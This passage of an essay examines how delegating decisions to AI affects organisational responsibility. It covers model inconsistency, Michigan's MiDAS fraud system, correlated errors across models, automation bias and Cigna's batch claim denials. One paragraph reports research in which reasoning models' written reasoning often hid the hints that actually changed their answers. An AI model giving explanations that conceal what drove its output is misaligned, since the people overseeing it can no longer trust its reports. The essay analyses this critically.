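Deference on p also affects who can be held responsible for the penalty. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees ask whether any decision procedure can allocate responsibility tidily among individuals. On their account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome under three conditions: they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, they contributed causally to that feature, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

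A procedure can fail by leaving a responsibility gap, which Braham and van Hees call a void, where nobody is responsible for some feature of the outcome. It can also fragment responsibility, so that different people are responsible for different features. They imagine an economics department choosing between Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

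Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure which can never produce a gap or fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. Without a dictator, some combination of choices and expectations will produce one defect or the other, though not every decision will. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, because gaps let culpable managers escape blame. That seems right, since fragmentation often just reflects the different parts people played.

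Braham and van Hees also dispute whether the discursive dilemma creates a responsibility gap. Pettit had argued that when a vote on premises produces a result every member opposes, none of them is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have blocked the result by voting against a premise they believed, so a gap appears only if such strategic voting is wrong. The reply works better for the employees than for the penalties panel. Someone bargaining over pay may vote tactically, but a panel member who believes Marek's money was income and records that it was not has made a false finding.

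An AI system that settles only p has a veto over the penalty but is not quite a dictator. An output of not-p blocks the penalty, but after an output of p the members can still block it by rejecting q. In Marek's case, however, A and C have already accepted q, so the output alone determines whether he pays. If the office let the system settle q as well, its outputs would determine every result and the members would only announce them.

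Even then, an AI system that cannot tell right from wrong would differ from a human dictator, who can take all of the responsibility. It fails Braham and van Hees's condition of agency, so it can fill the dictator's position without bearing the responsibility. The members may still be responsible for deferring if refusing was a reasonable option. If a manager has ordered them to follow the output, refusing may no longer be reasonable, and attention should turn to the manager. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is accountable. Their everyday example is a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper.

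The order of the steps matters too. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test, on which a person is responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm did not happen. Letting people act in turn, each knowing what the others have done, can close a gap, because someone late in the sequence may be able to guarantee that the harm is prevented, but it doesn't always work. In many US states a prisoner facing execution needs the support of both a clemency board and the governor to be spared. If the board refuses first and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible on this test. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused, and the governor had no power to overrule the board. Software that rejects claims before an official can see them has the same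 structure. Braham and van Hees's test is more plausible here, because it would blame the board for not doing what it could to reduce the chance of execution.

### The same case twice

An office can be consistent within each case and still have no single view across cases. If one caseworker counts overtime as regular income and another doesn't, the office has no view on overtime, even though each caseworker has one. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variability in professional judgment "noise".

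Much of the evidence comes from courts. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports research in which knowing who the judges were helped to predict the outcome, even without the details of the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted statistical models to individual judges' decisions and found that a model of one judge made sharply more errors on another judge's cases, although the judges' reasoning seemed to partly overlap. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, judges release defendants with a 75% risk of committing a crime at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. The review suggests that algorithms might do better simply by being more consistent. But consistency doesn't guarantee better decisions, since the review also describes a comparison in which a risk-assessment tool made more errors than the judges and was unnecessarily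 harsh.

A fixed rule has no noise of this kind, since the same inputs always give the same answer. Language models are less consistent. In early 2025, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 hard questions from US appeals that had split the judges and put each to three models 20 times in identical words. Even with the models set to be as predictable as possible, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments, which makes the organisation's reasons harder to identify.

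Newer measurements mostly show greater consistency, though they cover different tasks. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of AI-written answers ten times. Verdicts changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the model and the test. On the items where the main model's verdict ever changed, it changed about 40% of the time, so the inconsistency is concentrated in close calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 inputs eight times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) put 50 questions twice to five models specialised in making decisions, and four of them made the same choice both times on every question.

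An office can reduce the remaining noise by running a model several times and taking the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for the majority to match the model's verdict over 50 runs with 95% probability. An office could not do this with a caseworker, who would remember the earlier readings. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, suggests that models from different families also disagree with each other much less than people do. But consistent answers can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that, in repeated readings of contracts, some of the answers that never changed were incorrect. Reviewers who all rely on similar models may also share the same errors.

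Repeating a question doesn't help when the answer depends on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four older models 2,939 everyday moral dilemmas from an internet forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, roughly as many as repeating the question would. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, likewise found that older models could reach very different conclusions about insurance cover when the format of the question changed slightly. If current models share this weakness, two claimants with identical facts could get different answers because one of them presents those facts better.

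Organisations often consult past cases so that they treat similar new ones alike. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model in current use. The study took 65 refund, warranty and similar requests that the model approved on some attempts and refused on others, and showed it each request beside three near-copies with recorded decisions. Changing those decisions from "deny" to "approve", while keeping the facts the same, raised the model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. In one run, a warning that the records might be wrong cut the effect from 39 points to 22. An office that used such a model would risk repeating one clerk's old mistake in similar cases.

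Yao and colleagues did not detect this deference to past decisions in the largest Claude and GPT models. But when past cases were shown without their decisions, cases that deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request, by 13 to 41 points. DeepSeek's answers on one request suggest why. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund all six times when the request appeared beside three trivial or unfounded complaints, and refused it all six times when it appeared beside complaints from three guests who had lost their booking or had no hot water at all. The requests were chosen because they were close calls, and answers to clear cases would presumably change less. But an organisation most needs a settled view on close calls, and here the answer depended on which files a search happened to bring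 up.

A model that always decided the same case the same way could still give an organisation a view that the organisation had not chosen. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models judge whether someone needs long-term care, a question that Polish disability boards ask. They gave descriptions of people with conditions such as autism to 35 physicians and psychologists and to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ratings of how well a person functioned were not significantly associated with the decision about care in either group. This is weak evidence because there were so few experts, but it looks like the panel's problem inside a single judge, whose conclusion does not match the judge's own findings.

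The psychologists granted support more often than the physicians or the models did. The legal test depends on "basic life needs", a phrase the physicians and the models applied mainly to survival and self-care, and not to communication or social contact. The boards include both professions, along with educators and social workers, so their members can argue about what the phrase covers. A board that left the decision to one of these models would apply the same interpretation to every applicant, but it would be using the physicians' interpretation without ever having decided to adopt it.

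## Reasons-responsiveness: whether the procedure can register and act on reasons

An organisation can be consistent without responding to reasons. The averaging program in Ana's housing office treats every claimant alike, but nothing she writes about June can change its output. The office lacks reasons-responsiveness, which requires both receptivity (recognising relevant reasons) and reactivity (acting differently because of them). Delegating to AI can improve one without improving the other.

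### Receptivity and reactivity

The distinction between registering reasons and acting on them comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wanted to explain what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they start from the mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what it would have led to if the reasons had been different. The mechanism must also be the agent's own.

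Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. A receptive buyer would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. One such case is not enough, because a buyer who saw that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was, would be baffling and hardly seem responsible for the purchase. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, meaning that the reasons the agent would recognise must form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones. For reactivity, they require only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it, because they think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them.

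Many critics reject that last claim. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport although she knows she promised to. She would have left her flat for a million dollars, or if it had caught fire, so she passes the test for reactivity. But she seems less blameworthy than Thomas, who broke the same promise to watch a film. Coates and Swenson conclude that responsibility comes in degrees, and that it depends partly on how different the circumstances would have to be for the agent to react. A housing office that corrects its mistakes only when a newspaper calls is like Marcia, because it can react to some reasons but not to the ordinary ones that claimants give. On this view the office is also less blameworthy than a responsive one, even though it does more harm, which is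 why hollowing out is a concern.

We can put rough numbers on both capacities. Suppose the housing office flags 1,000 claimants for repayment, and 100 of their files contain a decisive excuse, such as proof that the office miscalculated the claimant's income. The procedure registers 40 of these excuses and cancels the demand in 30 of those cases, so 70 people have to pay money they don't owe. Its receptivity is 40 out of 100, and its reactivity is 30 out of 40.

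For 60 of them, the excuse was in the file but the office never registered it. The office has to fix this when it gathers facts, by asking clearer questions, leaving room for an explanation, or having a caseworker read the attachments. For the other ten, the office registered the excuse and nothing changed. Perhaps the caseworker had no authority to cancel a demand, or the rule imposed one regardless. Only a change to the deciding step would help these ten people. The office would spare 40 people if it acted on every excuse it already registers, and 75 if it registered all 100 and still acted on three-quarters of them.

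These figures can make a bad procedure look good. An office that cancelled half of its demands at random would spare about 50 of the 100 people with an excuse, more than the present procedure does, but it would also spare about 450 of the 900 with no excuse, all without responding to anyone's reasons. It also matters which 60 excuses the office misses. If tired caseworkers overlook them at random, the office is careless, but if all 60 concern a sick relative, because the form has no box for that, the office cannot register that type of reason.

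Todd and Tognazzini show why such blindness is a problem for the theory. They imagine Tony, who recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot recognise that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, since nobody's receptivity is perfect, yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you. The same problem arises if he is blind to a whole type of reason. They conclude that a responsible agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that actually applied. Similarly, an office's average receptivity does not help Ana if the office has no means of registering her explanation.

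### How a company responds to reasons

A company does not itself deliberate as a person does, so defenders of corporate responsibility have to say what mechanism it uses instead. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (Hess, 2014), Kendy Hess answers the objection that corporations are puppets of outside forces. She argues that they act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms, which consist of members doing their work guided by the corporation's commitments.

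In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) illustrate this with Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. Like the managers of Chez Louis, its directors reason from the company's commitments rather than their own. Directors who care about the environment might even vote to weaken Acme's environmental policy if it clashed with profit. Acme can respond to moral reasons in the same way. If it is committed to treating its suppliers properly, it can rely on members, committees or consultants to work out whether it is doing so, and act on what they find.

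A company does not necessarily register a reason when one of its employees does. Hess notes that if one member of Acme notices a new environmental harm and does nothing about it, the member has discovered the harm but Acme has not. Conversely, a company may return to good practice without anyone having intended it, as departments respond piecemeal to the mounting costs of pollution. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, adds that junior staff can contribute to a group's grasp of moral reasons if they can pass what they notice up the chain of command. An office therefore does not become more receptive when a caseworker reads Ana's explanation but has nowhere to record it.

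The philosopher Michael McKenna doubts that real corporations are sensitive to a wide enough range of reasons to be responsible. Björnsson and Hess reply that a corporation can draw richly on human cognition without losing its autonomy. This reply works if a person reads the letters a company receives, since that person can understand almost anything a correspondent can put into words. It does not apply to a company that has replaced its readers with six tick-boxes. If the company uses a language model instead, the reply may still hold, depending on what the model can recognise and where its output goes.

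### Whose reasons count

A company might register every complaint, and act on many, purely because complaints are bad for its reputation. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm argue in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* that corporate moral agency requires more. On their second-personal account, which draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, a corporation must be able to recognise that other people have the authority to make claims on it.

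Their example is an imaginary charity, ImpactCo, which runs good schools in the developing world and learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils. ImpactCo weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the crime. It understands the facts and reasons coherently from its goals, but it treats the children only as a risk to its mission, not as people to whom it owes an answer.

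Morrison and colleagues set three conditions. People must be able to form attitudes such as resentment towards the corporation. They must be able to start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes to the corporation. The corporation must be able to acknowledge their authority, which means giving weight to their claims because of who makes them, deliberating about them, and responding with a justification or amends.

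The condition about dialogue is the easiest to check. People can't talk to a corporation directly, so they need a forum, such as a complaints form, a social media platform or a court. Everyone must have access to at least one forum, either personally or through a representative, and the corporation must have a formal process for considering what people say there. Hiring someone to read comments on Twitter is not enough unless that person has to pass them on to the people who govern the corporation.

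Morrison and colleagues hold that a secret society is not a moral agent, because outsiders cannot resent or address something they don't know exists. But if such a society poisoned a reservoir, most people would blame it once they found out, and would not excuse it for being secret. Their conditions for moral agency are more convincing as a test of how well others can hold an organisation to account than as a test of whether it can do wrong.

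Used in that way, they show a limit of the numbers in the housing office example. A program that reads all the complaints and ranks them by the bad publicity they might cause could register far more than an overworked clerk. But an office that relied on the ranking would give almost no weight to a claimant nobody was likely to write about.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, impose penalties and collect the money. MiDAS ran on fixed rules known as logic trees. David Lawson, the judge in a later lawsuit, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) describes how it worked.

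When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they missed the deadline, the agency found by default that they had intentionally misled it. If they replied, certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent.

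Some of the discrepancies were artefacts of averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread them evenly over every week. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 every week, so eight truthful reports of no earnings would look false. Australia's Robodebt scheme later relied on averaging too.

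The penalty for fraud was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. Cahoo was partly to blame, since she admitted periodically deleting the agency's emails. But her failure to answer a questionnaire posted ten months after she stopped collecting benefits is poor evidence that she had obtained them by fraud.

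The agency had deliberately narrowed what claimants could tell it. Its consultants, CSG Government Solutions, suggested removing some answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as those to a question about whether the overpayment was a mistake. They also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants. That hesitation was arguably the main way the agency was receptive to a moral reason. But CSG also recommended keeping an examiner to review the system's decisions and telling claimants clearly that the questionnaire was about fraud. The agency's new form omitted that explanation, along with the old form's warning that silence would count as fraud.

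Staff decided some cases themselves but used the same logic trees. According to a later ruling in the case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, collections staff who received a call about an appeal told the claimant to hang up and ring customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its free phone numbers. By Morrison and colleagues' standard, the agency had forums but had not connected them to its decisions.

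How often was MiDAS wrong? The figure most people quote is 93%. It comes from a first state review, which, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported, covered 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The state then completed a larger review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

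| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the state reversed about 70% of these findings. In most of the reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, as one would expect of a procedure that could not register the absence of intent.

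The investigators' lower reversal rate does not prove that people made better decisions, because the cases that reached them may have been different, and a rate of 44% is still very poor. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on those cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down the first 6,872 reversals. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already held information that had arrived after the decision. The wage cases show that a human reviewer adds little when applying the same faulty rule, though an agency can learn a lot by contacting claimants.

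The philosophical difficulty is deciding which mechanism to test for responsiveness. If it is the program that issued findings overnight, that mechanism could not detect intent, and Todd and Tognazzini's reasoning about Tony would seem to excuse it. But the agency also had a wider procedure for writing and revising the logic trees, which could register the problem. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the trees used for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The record does not establish which director he told. In about August 2015 a later director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off because staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency could therefore recognise the reason and eventually act on it, and it is fair to blame it for building an automated procedure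 that could do neither.

The courts slowly reached much the same conclusion. In 2017 the agency settled a federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, and agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that another group of claimants, who had sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, could seek damages for violations of due process (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). In Cahoo's case, which also named individual officials, a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, *Mich.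 Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, 2023). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

### Reading reasons that nobody foresaw

MiDAS is a strong argument against fixed forms but not against AI in general, and in one respect it counts in favour of newer systems. A form can record only the reasons its designer thought of. A claimant who writes "I was in hospital and my sister filled this in" has given a relevant reason that fits no box. A language model can find that reason in a paragraph of free text, in most languages and at any hour, and can ask a follow-up question. Caseworkers can do this too, but an agency with tens of thousands of cases rarely employs enough of them, so the realistic alternative to a model is often a form.

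By Michigan's own figures, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency explained that hearings often bring out facts that nobody had given the agency before. Hearings are slow and expensive, and claimants have to know that they exist. If software could collect some of the same facts before the decision, fewer people would need a hearing.

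The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using AI in this way. A system known as "white mail" read letters and emails from benefit claimants and moved the most vulnerable people up the queue. This improves receptivity, since the department cannot register a plea for help that sits unread for weeks. But faster reading does not show that more claimants get the right decision. Showing that would require counting the excuses people gave and the decisions that changed because of them, as in the housing office example.

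Suppose the housing office buys a language model that registers 90 of the 100 excuses instead of 40. If caseworkers may still cancel a demand only on the grounds listed in the old manual, the office might go on cancelling 30. Its receptivity would then rise to 90%, while its reactivity would fall from 75% to 33%. Claimants would be no better off, and some might feel worse, because they would receive a courteous reply that showed the office understood their situation but still refused them. The office would in one way be more blameworthy than before, because it could no longer say that it didn't know about their excuses.

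A model that reads free text may also respond to things that are not reasons, such as the point of view from which a story is told, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with older models. A tick-box form at least excludes writing style, so an office that replaces boxes with paragraphs should check that a fluent and a clumsy account of the same facts get the same answer.

### Whether the stated reason moved the decision

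An organisation can appear responsive by answering a complaint with reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. MiDAS notified claimants that they had misled the agency or concealed information to obtain benefits, but did not explain why the agency thought they had done so intentionally. In many cases the actual reason was that the claimant had not answered a questionnaire. A claimant who knew this could have told the agency that the questionnaire went to an old address.

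The agency's later accounts were not always reliable either. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had moved house and said that she never received her questionnaires. An agency witness who reviewed her file thought that an examiner had made the fraud findings. Lawson found this curious because the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside each change of status, and the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

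Language models add a new version of this problem, because they can write a plausible justification for almost any result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, put hints at the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning would have misled a reader about what produced the answer. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning is not in itself evidence of how a model reached its answer.

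People also give explanations that miss what caused their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Deciding a benefit claim is not much like choosing stockings, and officials have notes and guidance to help them remember. Even so, an official who explains a refusal weeks later probably lacks perfect insight into what caused it. Delegation may widen this existing gap between decision and explanation. If a learned score leads to Ana's refusal and a language model then drafts the letter from her file, the model has no access to what raised the score to 0.71, so any reasons it gives for the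 score are guesses.

An office can test a model's reasons by running it again on an altered file. This would not work with a caseworker, who would remember the original. If the letter to Ana cites her overtime in June, the office can remove the overtime from a copy of her file and rerun the system, several times if the case is close. If the answer is still a refusal, the overtime did not decide the case, or at least not on its own. Fischer and Ravizza ask what would have happened if the reasons had been different, and here the office can find out by experiment.

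A second test, which works whoever or whatever made the decision, is whether the office will be bound by the reason it gave. On Pettit's account, an organisation's authorised statement commits it, so a reason that an official or a model supplied after the fact can become the office's reason if the office accepts that commitment. Suppose the letter says that Ana's overtime is likely to recur, and she sends a note from her employer showing that the colleague she covered for is back at work. If the office then pays her, its stated reason governed the decision, even if it did not originally cause it. If the office looks for another ground to refuse her, it did not treat the reason in its letter as binding.

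## Collective deliberation: whether members still reason together

An office can keep to the reasons in its letters even if its officials never discuss them, but it may then overlook evidence that only one official has noticed. Suppose member C of the penalties panel has found a signed loan agreement in Marek's file that A and B missed. C would lose two to one if the panel voted immediately on whether Marek under-reported his income, but if the members talked first, C could show the others the agreement and would probably change their minds.

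A vote counts members' judgments as they stand, and a sign-off adds one person's approval to an existing judgment. Collective deliberation, in which members first exchange and test reasons, can change the judgments themselves. It brings out facts that only one member knows, and it exposes mistakes, because B has to defend a reading of the form to someone who may not share it. Members also come to see the result as their own. If A still favours a penalty after hearing C and loses the vote, A knows why the panel decided otherwise and can explain the decision to an auditor, which an official who only clicked "approve" can't do.

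Human groups often deliberate badly. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which each member holds a different part of the decisive evidence and the group can find the best answer only by pooling it. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) summarises 65 such studies. Groups talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew, and they were far less likely to find the answer than groups that had all the evidence from the start. A fair test of AI has to compare it with human panels that have this weakness, in which C may never mention the loan agreement.

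### Five reviewers or one

A discussion does little good unless members bring separate judgments to it. Part of the reason is statistical, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for juries in 1785. Suppose five reviewers each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one reviewer's error makes another's no more likely. The majority, meaning at least three of them, will then be correct about 94% of the time.

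| Reviewers who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² | 20.5% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 | 41.0% |
| All five | 0.8⁵ | 32.8% |
| At least three | Sum of the above | 94.2% |

(There are ten ways to choose which three reviewers are right, and five ways to choose which four.)

Now suppose that all five consult the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, and repeat its answer. Their five votes then reflect only one judgment, so the majority is right 80% of the time, down from about 94%. If only two reviewers copy the model and three judge for themselves, the figure still falls, to 89.6%. Once three copy it, they form a majority, and the other two can no longer affect the result.

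On these figures, the five reviewers would do better to follow a model that was right 97% of the time than to judge independently, and their office would make fewer mistakes about what it owes people. But four of the five signatures would still add nothing, and an auditor who read the file would wrongly think that five people had weighed the claim.

Discussion can also undermine members' independence, since those who hear a confident colleague first may adopt that colleague's view. A chair can guard against this by asking everyone to write down their view before anyone speaks. The same precaution works with AI if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output.

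### Models that make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that giving each reviewer in an office a different model would restore less independence than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

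Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. This may be partly because very good models err mainly on questions that are misleading or whose official answer is wrong. Even so, an office that buys the best models from several suppliers may get less variety than it thinks. Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one.

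Shared errors also affect people who deal with several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer picked a model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should expect many refusals. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, the applicant can't count on a second employer to catch the error.

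*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

GPT-4o is now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen independent reviewers who were each right only 70% of the time would reach a correct majority about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could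 not identify which model was right.

Deliberation is supposed to solve this problem, because a lone dissenter can show the others the evidence. Han tested a version of it with groups of AI agents. In one task, several reports repeated the same prominent but false clue. Voting, repeated sampling and free debate did not correct the shared error. Requiring the group to check each report against its original record did, and small models with this rule beat a much larger model without it by 68 percentage points. Han designed the task to contain this fault, so the size of the effect is little guide to what would happen in real offices. The rule itself is easy to apply there, and it implies that a loan agreement in the file should outweigh the opinions of any number of reviewers who haven't opened it.

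### What happens to the person who checks

Most organisations that use AI for serious decisions keep a person in the procedure to check the output. This adds an independent judgment only if the person assesses the case themselves. Automation bias, the habit of trusting outputs indiscriminately, can lead that person to act on a wrong output or to miss something the system failed to flag.

In a much-discussed 2022 study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications were based on an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were good enough. Some recruiters had no AI, and some had a perfect predictor. The most informative comparison was between recruiters using two imperfect systems, one right about 85% of the time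 and the other about 75%. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was, and had 12 practice applications before the 32 that counted.

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems followed its advice more often, spent less time on each application and opened less of the information in it. They were also slightly less accurate than recruiters with the worse system, on a measure that took their confidence into account. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in which people examine the information themselves only when the machine leaves them in enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile. A more precise machine leaves them in doubt less often, including sometimes when it is wrong. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from people by giving them a worse system.

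Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. On his reading, recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse system and 74% with the better one. The better system alone was right 85% of the time. Its users can't have deferred to it completely, since that would have raised their score by about ten points. For simple predictions like these, Collins advises removing the recruiters. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because it was barely significant and the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as with different percentages.

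Collins is probably right about accuracy, but he is more confident in the results on time and effort, which matter more for deliberation. A recruiter who hasn't opened an application has no reasons to bring to a meeting about it. A firm that wants only accurate predictions can do without the recruiter, but it needs one who reads applications if it wants someone who can tell rejected candidates why they were turned down or notice that the mathematics test is a poor fit for the job.

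Some professionals manage to reason with a machine. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. In all three, the tools' results often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

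Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently worked the AI results into their final judgments. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices, ways of relating the tool's finding to their own and resolving any difference between them. This took considerable effort from already overstretched staff. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection, so only the lung cancer department had anything like an exchange of reasons between doctor and tool.

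The study cannot show why the lung cancer radiologists behaved differently, because the departments had different tools and different tasks. The tools also gave only a result. A current model can offer an explanation when a doctor asks, but a careful radiologist would still have to check the explanation against the scan.

### Cigna's batch denials

The clearest reported example of professionals signing off on decisions with almost no professional judgment comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), which compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

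According to company documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours.

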